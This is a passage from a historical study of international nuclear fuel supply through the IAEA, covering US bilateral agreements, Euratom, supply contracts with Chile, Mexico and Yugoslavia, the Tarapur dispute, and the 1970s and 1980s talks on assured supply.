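Japan promised not to use the uranium, or any plutonium it produced, for any military purpose, and not to transfer either abroad without the agency's written consent. It also agreed to obey a decision on safeguards during a dispute if the Board so ruled. These were the first safeguards the agency applied anywhere, but they did not last long. In a letter of 2 March 1962, the IAEA (1962) told Japan that the Board had cancelled further safeguards against diversion on the project because the amount of uranium was within a limit in the general rules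 the Board had adopted in January 1961.

Japan's purchase showed that Article IX could work when a donor and a buyer both wanted it to, but it did more for the agency's inspectors than for its role as a supplier. It gave other buyers little reason to follow. The target date for delivery was 1 November 1959, thirteen months after the Board took up the request, even though the order was for three tonnes of a material already in surplus, from a supplier looking for customers.

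### Congress and the choice of recipients

Little nuclear fuel crossed borders in these years, and most of what did bypassed the agency. The attitude of the US Congress helps explain the second fact more than the first.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed the United States to share nuclear material and technology under "agreements for cooperation", later called 123 agreements after the section of the act that governs them. The Atomic Energy Commission negotiated the terms, and the president then had to certify in writing that the agreement posed no unreasonable risk to American security. The agreement also had to spend thirty days before Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, so Congress could examine each recipient individually.

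Bechhoefer and Stein expected contributions to the IAEA to need periodic agreements of the same kind, but with the agency as the named partner. The agency's Board would choose the final recipient, and many members of Congress did not want American uranium to reach the Soviet Union or its allies.

In its first outline of the Statute, in 1954, the United States suggested giving the main donors special voting rights over the allocation of fissionable material. Negotiators also considered weighting votes by contribution but dropped the idea, largely because they could not agree how to value different materials. In the final text, each of the Board's 23 members had one vote and a simple majority could approve a project, so the United States could be outvoted on where the enriched uranium went, even though it had pledged almost all of it.

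Congress remained interested in these agreements. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy still had a subcommittee for them in April 1965, as its hearing record, *International Agreements for Cooperation* (1965), shows.

This explanation is strong for enriched uranium, because the United States was by far the largest potential donor. But it does not account for natural uranium, which several other members had offered, or explain why so few buyers asked the agency for the 5,000 kg that the United States had publicly promised to deliver for approved projects.

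### A better offer from Washington

Most of the agency's likely customers had made arrangements with the United States before the Statute entered into force. The United States signed its first agreement under the 1954 act with Turkey in May 1955. According to Bechhoefer and Stein, by early 1957 it had negotiated 41 agreements with 39 countries, 34 for research reactors and 7 for power. By the end of 1959 it had agreements with 42 countries.

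Rivalry with the Soviet Union encouraged the United States to supply other countries directly instead of through the IAEA. Both powers used research reactors to win friends, and if the United States had sent all its nuclear aid through the agency, it would have given up a diplomatic tool that the Soviet Union continued to use. Senator John Pastore warned that the United States would lose the battle in Asia if Moscow were first to bring atomic energy there. By 1968 the Soviet Union had cooperation agreements with 26 countries. It asked recipients to promise peaceful use and return the spent fuel, but did not require inspections.

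Buying directly was also simpler. A state that wanted the agency's help had to justify its project to the Board and then settle terms with both the agency and, usually, the supplier. The Board had to consider whether the applicant could obtain the material by other means, so a country that could buy directly had a weaker claim. A direct buyer dealt with one government, or with a company that would also build the reactor. A US government report on 1958, published by the State Department, records that British firms contracted that year to sell large reactors to Italy and Japan.

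Bechhoefer and Stein warned in 1957 that the agency might find practically every feasible project under way elsewhere, and they proposed three remedies. The great powers could hand their bilateral programmes over to the agency, put it in charge of only the safeguards, or reserve certain types or sizes of reactor for it. American agreements concluded after mid-1956 provided for talks on adapting them once the agency existed, with particular attention to safeguards, but did not commit either side to buying or selling fuel through the agency.

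### The missing safeguards

The agency opened without an inspection system, partly because of the Cold War. The Board held 25 meetings on whether to recruit the first staff for its safeguards division, and it did not approve general rules until January 1961. Those rules covered only reactors producing up to 100 megawatts of heat, which included research reactors but not large power stations. An American official could reasonably have argued that supplying fuel under American inspection was safer.

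The Japanese sale weakens this argument, because the Board wrote safeguards for that single contract without a general system. Later events weaken it further. The Soviet Union began to support safeguards in 1963, and the agency then developed a fuller system. Suppliers and buyers with bilateral agreements increasingly asked the agency to take over inspections, but they continued to arrange the fuel supply themselves. If the lack of safeguards had kept states from trading fuel through the agency, they should have begun doing so once its inspectors were available.

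### Too much uranium and too few reactors

In 1953 Eisenhower assumed that nuclear fuel was scarce and that cheap atomic electricity was near. According to *Looking back*, a 1987 article by the former IAEA official Fischer, neither assumption held by 1957. There was a glut of nuclear fuel and competitive nuclear power was still far off, so the agency would have had few customers for its fuel even if it had built up a stockpile.

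Uranium prices fell as the market turned. Sufrin's 1962 newspaper report, *U.K. Uranium Purchase ‘Will Help Canada’*, described a British contract for 24 million pounds of Canadian uranium over ten years at $5 a pound. Five years earlier, the two sides had planned for the same amount to be delivered in four years at $8 a pound.

The surplus left little reason for a bank of natural uranium. Very few countries could make enriched uranium, however, and enrichment remained secret after most other nuclear technology had become public in 1955. Buyers still depended on a few governments, and an international reserve could in principle have given them some protection. But the United States had plenty of enriched uranium and was eager to supply its friends, so few of them had reason to worry about a cut-off.

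The late arrival of nuclear power kept quantities small, but it cannot explain why buyers bypassed the agency. The 34 American agreements for research reactors show that there were customers in the 1950s, and when orders for power reactors rose sharply from the mid-1960s, most buyers still dealt directly with suppliers.

### The Euratom decision and Cole's protest

The agency's prospects suffered their largest setback in 1958. France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had founded the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), which began work in January of that year. In August the US Congress approved a joint programme with Euratom to build nuclear power stations in the six countries. The United States would supply the enriched fuel, guarantee its performance and provide a market for the plutonium. It also accepted Euratom's safeguards as equivalent to the IAEA's,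 which shut the agency out of the region where nuclear power seemed most likely to grow outside the United States.

*The Principles of Nuclear Control* (Ozga 2001) shows from official records why the American government supported Euratom. It wanted Western Europe to integrate and to stand firm against the Soviet Union. It hoped that common institutions would restrain nuclear rivalry between France and West Germany, and it valued the European market for reactors. Officials also saw Euratom as the best chance to set up a full safeguards system in a region where nuclear industry would soon develop.

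On paper, Euratom was in some respects stronger than the IAEA. It owned the special fissile material in its members' civilian programmes, an idea that dated from the ownership plans of 1946, and the European Court could issue binding rulings in disputes over its safeguards. But France had insisted on remaining free to develop weapons, and the inspectors belonged to the same community as the plants they inspected.

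Sterling Cole, the IAEA's first director general, criticised bilateral agreements for undercutting one of the agency's main functions and called for a change of policy. He knew well why Congress liked these agreements, having chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy as a Republican congressman. According to Ozga, Cole argued that American support for Euratom broke with the idea that the IAEA would eventually control all fissionable material. He said the United States was dividing countries into those it trusted, those it trusted more and those it did not trust at all.

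Cole lost the argument, but his complaint about unequal treatment was sound, because countries outside Europe could now ask why they should accept international inspectors when the six countries inspected themselves. Euratom only partly explains why the bank was empty, however. Countries in Latin America and Asia were unaffected by the decision and still bought most of their material directly.

### Which explanation is enough

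The direct agreements alone would have left the bank almost unused. Even if uranium had been scarce, reactors cheap and inspectors ready in 1957, a country with an American agreement would still have had a promise of fuel for several years, a buyer for its plutonium and a single government to deal with. Under Article IX, it could normally count on only one year's supply, after a vote by a Board divided by the Cold War. Since it was not obliged to use the agency, it had no reason to choose the less convenient seller.

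Congress's wish to choose recipients is also nearly enough to explain why states bypassed the IAEA, but mainly because it helped produce those agreements. If Congress had instead refused to sell directly and sent all American fuel through the IAEA, the agency would have had a modest business in research-reactor fuel, even during the glut. The Soviet Union and Britain could still have taken some of its customers.

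Surplus uranium and the slow start of nuclear power would have kept any bank small until the mid-1960s. The lack of safeguards and the Euratom decision weakened the bank further, but neither alone would have left it empty. The agency was a weak supplier because states could trade nuclear material without it, a principle Lodge had set out in 1954. Such a bank could attract only buyers who distrusted their suppliers, could not obtain a direct agreement or had a political reason to prefer an international seller, and there were few of them in the 1950s and 1960s.

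## Reactor fuel supplied through the IAEA, 1958 to today

The few buyers who preferred an international seller used Article XI of the Statute, which lets a member ask the agency for help obtaining material or equipment for a particular project. If the Board of Governors approves the project, the supplier sends the fuel to the buyer and the IAEA becomes a party to the contract, now usually called a Project and Supply Agreement. The agency has arranged fuel for research reactors this way since Japan's purchase in 1959, and in 1974 it also did so for two power stations.

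The legal basis for most of the fuel is the old American pledge. In 1959 the IAEA signed agreements with the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain that turned their offers into standing commitments. The American agreement, of 11 May 1959, is a 123 agreement with the IAEA rather than a country, so a state with no 123 agreement of its own can still buy American fuel through the agency. Mexico did this for decades. It signed its first bilateral nuclear agreement with the United States only in 2018, according to Mexico News Daily's *Mexico-US nuclear energy agreement comes into force*.

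### How Chile obtained 33 kg of uranium

A 2011 sale to Chile shows the whole procedure. Its terms appear in the IAEA's *Agreement between the International Atomic Energy Agency, the Government of Chile* (2012).

Chile asked for about 33 kg of uranium, enriched to less than 20%, to fuel two research reactors near Santiago, RECH-1 and RECH-2. That amount contains at most 6.6 kg of uranium-235, less than a tenth of the IAEA's significant quantity for LEU. A large power reactor uses about 600 times as much uranium in a year as Chile requested.

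Under Article XI of the IAEA Statute, an applicant must explain the purpose and extent of its project, and the agency may send experts to examine it. The Board then considers whether the project is useful and feasible, whether the applicant has the plans, money and staff to carry it out, and whether its safety standards are adequate. It also considers the applicant's other sources of supply and how to share the agency's resources fairly, with attention to poorer countries. The Board approved Chile's project on 10 March 2011.

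Under the three-party contract, the IAEA agreed to ask the United States to permit the export, and the United States agreed to approve it, subject to the 1959 agreement. Chile and the United States settled the price, delivery dates and shipping in a separate contract. Neither the United States nor the IAEA guaranteed that the uranium would suit the reactors. The three-party contract took effect on 16 December 2011, nine months after the Board's decision.

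Chile's uranium went directly from the seller to the buyer, but in other cases the uranium formally passed through the agency. Under the IAEA's *Text of the Agreement of 2 December 1983* (1984), the United States would transfer 12,896 grams of uranium enriched to 19.9% to the agency, which would transfer it to Morocco for a training reactor in Rabat. Chile's first agreement, in the IAEA's *Texts of the Instruments Concerning the Agency's Assistance to Chile* (1970), was a lease, so Chile did not become the owner of that uranium.

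Chile promised not to use the uranium, or any plutonium produced from it, for nuclear weapons, other nuclear explosives, research on either, or any military purpose. Earlier pledges were looser. Finland's 1964 agreement with the IAEA, for example, ruled out only military purposes, so a state could still call a nuclear explosion peaceful, as India did in 1974.

The pledge and the safeguards last as long as any of the material remains in Chile or under Chilean control, unless all three parties agree that it is no longer usable. If Chile extracted plutonium from the spent fuel and used it to produce more plutonium, the safeguards would cover the new plutonium too. Leaving the IAEA would not release Chile, because under the Statute a member that withdraws is still bound by its project contracts. If the Board finds a violation and Chile does not correct it, the Board can suspend assistance and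 call for the return of the material, but it has no means of taking the material by force.

Chile also may store, process or alter the fuel only under conditions and in facilities acceptable to all three parties, and it may not enrich the fuel further unless they amend the agreement. Morocco's contract was stricter about location, requiring the fuel to stay at the school that ran the reactor unless Morocco and the United States agreed otherwise. But the contract gave the IAEA no say in that decision or in where Morocco could reprocess the fuel.

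Chile had to send the IAEA a detailed safety analysis at least 30 days before any of the uranium arrived, and it needed the agency's consent to begin the operations described in the analysis.

### Who has used the procedure

The IAEA publishes these contracts one at a time, as information circulars. The circulars record at least 22 supply agreements with eleven countries.

| Recipient | Supply agreements | Use |
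|---|---|---|
| Yugoslavia | 5 | Four for a research reactor, one for the Krško power station |
| Mexico | 4 | A research reactor, a training facility and two units at the Laguna Verde power station |
| Chile | 2 | Research reactors |
| Finland | 2 | A research reactor |
| Iran | 2 | A research reactor |
| Romania | 2 | Irradiation studies and research reactor fuel |
| Colombia, Indonesia, Japan, Morocco, Nigeria | 1 each | Research reactors and fuel development |

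The true total is higher, probably several dozen. For example, Fischer also mentions 1962 IAEA agreements covering research reactors in Pakistan and the Congo.

The United States was the usual supplier, but there were others. China provided a small reactor and its fuel under the IAEA's *Project and Supply Agreement* with Nigeria. Argentina supplied fuel for Iran's research reactor under the IAEA's *Additional Supply Agreement of 9 December 1988* (1990).

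Most of these countries had small nuclear programmes and needed a few kilograms at a time. States with closer ties to the industry usually buy research reactor fuel directly. Belgium's nuclear research centre, for instance, ordered LEU fuel for its BR2 reactor from the French manufacturer Framatome, which had delivered test assemblies in April 2025 (World Nuclear News, *Framatome to supply low-enriched fuel for Belgium's BR2 research reactor*).

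### Safeguards on the fuel, not the country

For a state outside the NPT, a supply agreement could be the only reason to admit inspectors. They had the right to inspect the supplied fuel, the reactor that used it and any plutonium that resulted, but nothing else in the country.

Chile accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material in 1995. In an earlier safeguards agreement with the IAEA, it pledged to make only peaceful use of the fuel elements that Britain had supplied to the research reactor at La Reina, and of any nuclear material produced from them. If Chile had built a second reactor nearby and fuelled it with its own uranium, the earlier agreement would not have covered that reactor.

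Inspectors therefore had to follow particular batches of material. Fischer explains that the IAEA's first safeguards system, adopted in 1961, distinguished between items permanently under safeguards, such as a reactor that a state had placed under inspection, and plants that inspectors had a right to enter only while safeguarded fuel was there.

Item-based safeguards, which covered individual plants and fuel supplies, gave the agency access to countries that would not have accepted anything broader, and made it harder to turn imported fuel into a bomb. But they did not stop a state from building a weapons programme alongside the inspected reactor, and imported fuel could help such a programme by freeing the state's own uranium for it. Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, made its bomb material in plants that were not under safeguards. Fischer considers item-based safeguards clearly inadequate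 to deter the spread of nuclear weapons.

When a state joined the NPT and accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material, separate inspections for each project became redundant. The IAEA suspended its project safeguards in Finland in 1972 and for Yugoslavia's research reactor in 1974. It did not cancel the project agreements, which could matter again if a state left the NPT. A state can withdraw at three months' notice, and its NPT safeguards would end with its membership, but a contract like Chile's would still bind it for as long as the supplied material remained.

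### From highly enriched to low-enriched fuel

Molotov's warning that Atoms for Peace would spread bomb material also applied to the IAEA's own deliveries. The 1959 agreements generally limited enrichment to 20%, but the United States and Britain agreed to supply more highly enriched uranium for research. In December 1972, the IAEA, the United States and Yugoslavia amended one of their contracts to allow up to 4,800 grams of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to about 70%, nearly a fifth of a significant quantity of HEU. Yugoslavia paid the agency, which paid the US Atomic Energy Commission. Mexico received plutonium for a training facility under a 1967 contract in the IAEA's *Texts of the Instruments Connected with the Agency's Assistance*.

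In 1978 the United States started a programme to convert research reactors to LEU, with IAEA support. By 2020, of 171 research reactors built to use HEU, 71 had switched to LEU, 28 had shut down and 72 still used HEU, according to IAEA figures reported by NucNet. World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights work to convert research reactors* reports that almost 3,500 kg of HEU had left reactor sites with the agency's help.

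The United States could use Project and Supply Agreements to send LEU to countries that were giving up HEU. In April 2009, American officials visited Chile and found that its spent HEU fuel from Britain and France qualified for removal to the United States, according to a diplomatic cable in CIPER's *Cable 208394, Esfuerzos de la iniciativa para reducir la amenaza global*. The IAEA Board approved 33 kg of LEU for Chile two years after the visit.

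The agency has also helped to remove fuel from reactors that no longer need it. The United States, Britain, Venezuela and the IAEA recently removed the last 13 kg of HEU from a closed research reactor near Caracas. The material went to the United States, which plans to convert it to LEU for its own use. World Nuclear News' *Joint effort sees research reactor fuel removed from Venezuela* describes the IAEA's contribution as guidance, training and technical expertise.

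### Laguna Verde and Krško

Power stations need far more fuel than research reactors, and need it for decades. In 1974 the IAEA became a party to supply contracts for two power stations, Laguna Verde in Mexico and Krško in Yugoslavia (now Slovenia).

The IAEA's *Texts of the Instruments Concerning the Agency's Assistance to Mexico* (1974) includes the contract for Laguna Verde's second unit. Mexico wanted to buy a 650-megawatt reactor from an American manufacturer and have the US Atomic Energy Commission enrich its uranium for the life of the plant. Such a unit needs about 13 tonnes of fuel a year, some 400 times what Chile ordered in 2011. The Board approved the project on 13 June 1974, and the parties signed the next day.

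Under the contract, Mexico would take ownership of the enriched uranium at the American plant. When the shipment left the United States, title would pass from Mexico to the IAEA and "immediately and instantaneously" back to Mexico, presumably so that the sale would count as a supply through the IAEA. The long-term contract between Mexico and the Commission governed price and delivery. If they ended that contract, they had only to notify the agency, and the supply agreement would end too, though the agency would keep its safeguards rights. The IAEA expressly did not guarantee supply.

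Mexico accepted this arrangement for political reasons. According to the US State Department's *Nuclear Physical Security Discussions* (1978), a cable from the American embassy, Mexico had long preferred multilateral to bilateral cooperation in atomic energy and had placed the whole Laguna Verde project under IAEA agreements. Mexican officials therefore resented what they saw as an American demand to inspect security at the site before sending more fuel. They had believed the IAEA agreement and the contract with the Commission settled the matter. Mexican newspapers accused Washington of withholding uranium to force down the price of Mexican natural gas, an accusation the embassy dismissed as one of many "wild charges".

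Construction was running late, which made the dispute less urgent. The two units started up in 1990 and 1995, according to El Universal's *Mexico supports nuclear non proliferation and peaceful conflict resolution*. Mexico eventually accepted a direct relationship with the United States under a bilateral agreement that took effect in November 2022, according to Nuclear News' *U.S.-Mexico civil nuclear pact enters into force* (2022).

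Yugoslavia signed its three-party agreement for Krško on 14 June 1974, the same day as Mexico. That August, the investors ordered a 632-megawatt plant from the American company Westinghouse, according to NEK, the plant's operator. The United States then asked for additional bilateral safeguards, although Yugoslavia had joined the NPT and already accepted IAEA safeguards. The two governments agreed on the supply of equipment in May 1977, but the fuel was still in dispute a year later.

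Shea, who directed international programmes at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, sent the Commission the draft settlement in *Proposed Exchange of Notes with Yugoslavia* (1978). Yugoslavia had earlier promised not to re-export American equipment and materials, and under the draft this promise would extend to all of Krško's American fuel. Yugoslavia could store the spent fuel at home, send it to the United States for a fee if practicable, or reprocess or dispose of it under international arrangements that both governments accepted. In return, the United States would affirm its "interest" in issuing export licences on time.

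Yugoslavia objected that these demands changed an existing agreement, and its contract with the IAEA strengthened its case. It still had to negotiate the new terms directly with the United States. Its draft letter to the IAEA's director general asked the IAEA, as a party to the 1974 agreement, to request a prompt US export licence.

The IAEA was useful to Mexico and Yugoslavia as long as the United States was willing to sell. It gave them a legal route to American fuel and let them accept inspection without appearing to submit to the supplier. The United States still decided whether each shipment left the country, and it could add conditions after the contracts were in force. The IAEA could request a licence on a buyer's behalf, but it had no uranium of its own to supply if the United States refused.

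## Supply cut-offs and the failed talks on assured supply, 1974 to 1987

Until 1974, few buyers of reactor fuel worried that a supplier would stop delivering, but two events that year gave them reason to. On 18 May India exploded a nuclear device, and Canada and the United States later attached new conditions to fuel they had already agreed to supply. In July the United States stopped signing new contracts to enrich uranium. Its reasons were commercial, but its customers felt just as exposed because it had a near monopoly on enrichment outside the communist countries.

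### India's test and the new export rules

India had made the plutonium for its device in Cirus, a research reactor that Canada had supplied under an agreement allowing only peaceful uses. The Indian government called the explosion peaceful and said it had kept the agreement. Canada disagreed and ended all nuclear cooperation with India. *Nuclear Fuel Assurance* (Neff and Jacoby, 1979), a study for the US Department of Energy, describes the test as a startling reminder that such agreements could not prevent the misuse of exports.

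Governments also worried about what other countries were buying. In June 1975 West Germany agreed to supply Brazil with up to eight power reactors, an enrichment plant and a pilot reprocessing plant. France was negotiating to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan. None of the three buyers had a nuclear power programme large enough to need such plants, according to Lawrence Scheinman's 1987 book on the IAEA, excerpted in Gruber's *Reading Material On Nonproliferation*. The sales contracts provided for safeguards, but inspectors could not stop an owner from seizing the separated plutonium.

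The United States brought the main exporters together in London as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2011) describes the group as a direct response to the Indian test. Under the group's guidelines, exporters would require safeguards on every item on an agreed list and show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. The United States had wanted them to supply only countries with full-scope safeguards, meaning safeguards on all their nuclear material. France and West Germany refused, largely because they hoped to sell to Argentina, Brazil and South Africa.

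The suppliers met in secret and did not consult developing countries. Many of these countries accused them of forming a cartel and of breaking the promise in Article IV of the NPT to share nuclear technology.

### The American order book

Until 1973, a utility could sign a "requirements" contract under which the US government enriched as much uranium as the utility's reactor needed. The Nixon administration wanted private companies to take over enrichment, and firm orders so that it could plan new capacity. From September 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission accepted only fixed commitments. A customer had to order the enrichment for a reactor's first core eight years ahead and commit soon afterwards to about ten years of reloads. It also had to pay a substantial sum in advance and faced heavy penalties if it cancelled.

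Customers rushed to secure enrichment contracts. By July 1974 the fixed contracts covered 166,000 megawatts of reactor capacity, a quarter of it abroad. Requests for another 91,000 megawatts were waiting, more than four-fifths of them from foreign buyers. The government could not legally sell more enrichment than its plants could perform, so it stopped taking new orders.

Some of the customers left waiting received conditional contracts, which would take effect only if the United States began to recycle plutonium as fuel. A month later President Nixon promised that the United States would honour these contracts even if it did not recycle plutonium. The shortage never came, because growth in electricity demand slowed and utilities postponed reactors. By the end of 1977 customers had given up 25 of the 27 conditional contracts, and South Korean buyers had converted the other two into ordinary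 ones.

The damage to confidence lasted longer. Some foreign reactor makers suspected the United States of trying to tie up customers before European enrichment plants could compete. European utilities had been buying enrichment from the Soviet Union since 1970. Urenco dates from the same year, and in 1972 France set up the Eurodif consortium, in which Iran later took a stake. Buyers therefore already had alternatives, and the American suspension gave them a strong reason to use them. Scheinman calls it "a classic case of shooting oneself in the foot", since the United States lost influence over other countries' nuclear programmes along with its customers.

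The fixed contracts also pushed up the price of natural uranium, because customers had to find enough to deliver to the enrichment plants on schedule. Australia was holding back exports, and the reactor maker Westinghouse had promised its customers uranium it did not have. The American spot price rose from $7 a pound at the end of 1973 to $35 two years later.

### Canada's embargo

In December 1974 Canada asked its uranium customers to renegotiate their agreements. It wanted a veto over reprocessing and over transfers to other countries, and a promise not to build nuclear explosives, even "peaceful" ones. It gave them a year, then extended the deadline twice by six months. When Japan, Switzerland and the Euratom countries had still not agreed, Canada suspended deliveries to them at the start of 1977.

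Euratom was the hardest case. Its members had agreed to let nuclear material move freely among them, but Canada did not want its uranium to reach France, which had not joined the NPT or accepted the same safeguards as the other members. The embargo held up contracts worth more than $300 million, and Canadian uranium companies pressed their government to settle.

Under an interim agreement in December 1977, Canada accepted consultation instead of a veto, and the Euratom countries agreed not to send Canadian uranium to France. Japan had less bargaining power and accepted Canada's right of approval a month later.

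No reactor lost output because of the embargo, and Canadian officials had checked beforehand that it would not affect electricity supply. Neff and Jacoby explain that fuel took so long to process, and utilities and governments held such large stocks, that most major nuclear countries could have run their reactors for three to six years without new uranium. Countries with small programmes had somewhat less time.

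This estimate weakens the case for a fuel bank as an emergency store. Buyers worried more about whether a supplier would keep to a contract for the ten or twenty years a utility needed to recover the cost of a reactor. A bank could help with that only if buyers trusted that its rules would not change.

### The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act

American nuclear exports became less predictable even before Congress changed the law. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an independent body, licensed exports, and in March 1975 its commissioners began to review sensitive cases themselves. The resulting delays looked from abroad like an export ban, and West Germany's research minister said they showed the need for energy independence.

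After a transition period, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 barred American nuclear exports to states without nuclear weapons unless they had full-scope safeguards. These states also had to guarantee that they would make no nuclear explosives and would physically protect the material, and they needed American approval before reprocessing the fuel or passing it on. The conditions applied even to deliveries under agreements the United States had signed years earlier. If the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a licence, the president could override it, but Congress could then block the export by a majority vote in both chambers.

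Congress was willing to make exceptions for allies. Euratom's agreement gave the United States no say over reprocessing, and the Act allowed the president to waive the requirement while the two sides negotiated. In 1980 Carter extended the waiver for another year, arguing that halting cooperation would harm America's reputation as a reliable partner and its efforts against proliferation.

The Act also directed the president to seek international guarantees of fuel supply through a new International Nuclear Fuel Authority. Its benefits would go only to states without nuclear weapons that built no new enrichment or reprocessing plants under their own control and placed any existing ones under international auspices and inspection. Congress was asking other countries to rely on American promises in the same law that changed the terms of earlier ones, and the authority was never set up.

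### Tarapur

India's dispute with the United States over the Tarapur power station, north of Bombay, lasted longer than any of these. In an agreement of 8 August 1963, reproduced in the IAEA's *INFCIRC/154*, the two countries agreed to cooperate on the station for thirty years. *From the Peaceful Atom to the Peaceful Explosion* reports that the offer of a favourable loan from the US Export-Import Bank had led India to turn down French reactors that came without safeguards.

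The United States promised to supply all the LEU the station needed. India promised to use no other enriched uranium there until 1993, so it could not simply turn to another seller when deliveries were late. India also agreed to accept safeguards, which the IAEA took over in 1971.

By March 1978 an American shipment of 7.6 tonnes of enriched uranium for India's Tarapur power station was six months overdue. The station needed 17 to 21 tonnes a year and had cut its output. Three American campaign groups had asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to hold public hearings on the exports, and the commission had put off its decision. The Lok Sabha's *Reported Decision of United States to Put Off Release of Enriched Uranium* (1978), a record of India's lower house, gives Prime Minister Morarji Desai's reply to his critics. He said he could have had "a copious supply immediately" by signing the NPT,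 but would rather close Tarapur. He also refused to call the agreement broken, because the Americans had delayed the fuel, not denied it.

A month later President Carter authorised a shipment himself. In Carter (1978), *Executive Order 12055*, he gave the reason the Act required, that withholding the fuel would seriously harm American efforts against proliferation. In June 1980 he also authorised the supply of 39,718 kg of LEU, enough for about two years. This time the commission had voted unanimously against the licences. It had also rejected the State Department's view that the requirement for full-scope safeguards did not yet apply to these licences, as Brzezinski told Carter in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs*.

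Warren Christopher, the deputy secretary of state, defended the sale before Congress, arguing that if the United States stopped supplying India, it would probably consider itself free of its obligations and might then reprocess the American fuel already at Tarapur. The House of Representatives voted 298 to 98 against the shipments that September. The Senate allowed them by 48 votes to 46, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, and that was enough for the sale to proceed. India received only one of the two shipments.

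P. V. Narasimha Rao, India's foreign minister, set out his government's legal case in the Lok Sabha's *Reported Decision of United States Government to Terminate Nuclear Fuel Supply Agreement* (1981). He said that the 1963 agreement had the force of a treaty and that the United States could not change it with a domestic law passed fifteen years later. American officials replied that they had to obey their own law and suggested ending the agreement amicably.

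In July 1982 the United States proposed that France supply the fuel instead, with the rest of the agreement unchanged. France had no law like the American one. India accepted in principle, but the talks soon stalled because France wanted safeguards to continue after 1993. France did not object to reprocessing, on which India and the United States also disagreed, according to *Supply of Nuclear fuel for the Tarapur Atomic Power Plant* (1982), a record of the Rajya Sabha, India's upper house. French fuel arrived in May 1983. France stopped supplying Tarapur when the arrangement ended in October 1993, as Down To Earth's *France stops supply of uranium* (1993) reported.

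Despite the American pressure, India did not sign the NPT or open its other plants to inspectors, and the station kept running. The French arrangement did preserve the safeguards at Tarapur for the time being, which a complete break might not have done. Critics in the United States thought India had been treated too leniently. The Wisconsin Project's *Tarapur* argued that India was in breach of the agreement and that the United States should have France suspend deliveries, because India claimed that plutonium from the later fuel would eventually be free of all restrictions.

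### The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation

Carter proposed the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation (INFCE) in April 1977. He had decided that the United States would defer commercial reprocessing, and he hoped other countries would do the same. Many of them saw plutonium as a future fuel that would reduce their dependence on imported uranium. A joint technical study would let the two sides examine alternatives without first settling their dispute.

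Forty countries attended the opening conference in Washington that October, and 66 countries and five international organisations had joined by the end. Skjoldebrand, in *The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation*, counts 134 working group meetings. The participants agreed at the start that INFCE was not a negotiation and that its results would bind nobody.

| Working group | Chaired by |
|---|---|
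| 1. Fuel and heavy water | Canada, Egypt, India |
| 2. Enrichment | France, West Germany, Iran |
| 3. Assured long-term supply | Australia, Philippines, Switzerland |
| 4. Reprocessing and plutonium recycling | Japan, United Kingdom |
| 5. Fast breeder reactors | Belgium, Italy, Soviet Union |
| 6. Spent fuel | Argentina, Spain |
| 7. Waste | Finland, Netherlands, Sweden |
| 8. Advanced fuel cycles and reactors | South Korea, Romania, United States |

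Working Group 3 found that governments had rarely interrupted supply, but that the fear of interruption could itself hold back nuclear power. It proposed mainly market remedies, through flexible long-term contracts, a healthy spot market, more suppliers and buyers investing in the plants that served them. It also wanted governments to apply export controls more uniformly and predictably. It said that before signing a long-term contract, a supplier that claimed a veto over reprocessing should, where possible, explain how it would use that veto.

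*Summary of INFCE Overview Report* (Hanrahan, 1980), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes two kinds of backup that the group examined. One was a "safety network", in which utilities would lend or swap fuel from their own stocks for a limited time. The other was an international nuclear fuel bank with supplier and consumer states as members. It would hold natural uranium and LEU, or claims to them, and release them to a member whose supplier had defaulted on a contract, unless the member had caused the default by breaking its non-proliferation undertakings.

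That exception would have made Tarapur a difficult case. Before releasing any fuel, the bank would have had to decide whether the 1974 test broke India's undertakings, the question that had led to the cut-off.

INFCE's main technical conclusion disappointed Washington. The Commission of the European Communities' *International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation (INFCE)* (1980) reported that no fuel cycle was entirely free of proliferation risk, and none was inherently incompatible with non-proliferation. The risk depended on circumstances that varied between countries and over time. New technical processes could make only a limited difference, so the American search for a radically safer fuel cycle was unlikely to succeed. Carter could not use this result to show that other countries should give up plutonium, and the European Commission took it as support for keeping the plutonium option open.

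The reports nevertheless gave the American position some support. The working groups concluded that countries could store spent fuel safely for long periods and that recycling plutonium in ordinary reactors would save little money at best. Gerard Smith, the US representative, told the final conference in February 1980 that his government did not agree with every statement in the reports but still thought it prudent to put off a "plutonium economy".

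Since technical fixes offered so little, INFCE put more weight on institutions. It favoured multinational plants, which might eventually become regional fuel cycle centres. The IAEA had studied such centres between 1975 and 1977, chiefly as a way for countries to share one large reprocessing plant instead of building small national ones. No group of countries adopted the idea. Separate talks began on placing surplus plutonium in IAEA custody, and a new committee in Vienna took up the question of fuel supply.

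### The Committee on Assurances of Supply

The IAEA Board set up the Committee on Assurances of Supply in June 1980. According to the United Nations' *Preparation of the Conference* (1982), the committee was to advise on how countries could obtain nuclear material, equipment, technology and services "on a more predictable and long-term basis", under mutually acceptable non-proliferation conditions. It was also to advise on the agency's role. About fifty states attended its sessions and agreed to make every effort to decide by consensus.

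One working group dealt with the principles of nuclear cooperation. It catalogued draft principles submitted by governments and condensed them into a single text. In April 1982 the committee went through this text line by line. It found wording for several disputed passages that many members could accept, provided they agreed on the document as a whole. The committee told the Board that the prospects for consensus were good.

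A second group worked on emergency supply. The IAEA secretariat described four possible mechanisms, and the group based a more detailed design on a paper from Yugoslavia, which had recently had its own dispute over fuel for Krško. The committee also planned to discuss "revision mechanisms", procedures for changing the terms of an existing agreement.

The members could not agree on how far a supplier could change its conditions after promising to deliver. Buyers wanted the conditions to stay as signed unless both parties agreed to change them. Suppliers wanted to keep the right to tighten them and, if necessary, to stop deliveries. A procedure for renegotiation could not remove this conflict, because the parties would still have to decide whether deliveries continued while they talked. The buyer could refuse every change and still receive fuel if deliveries continued, but had no assurance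 of supply if they stopped.

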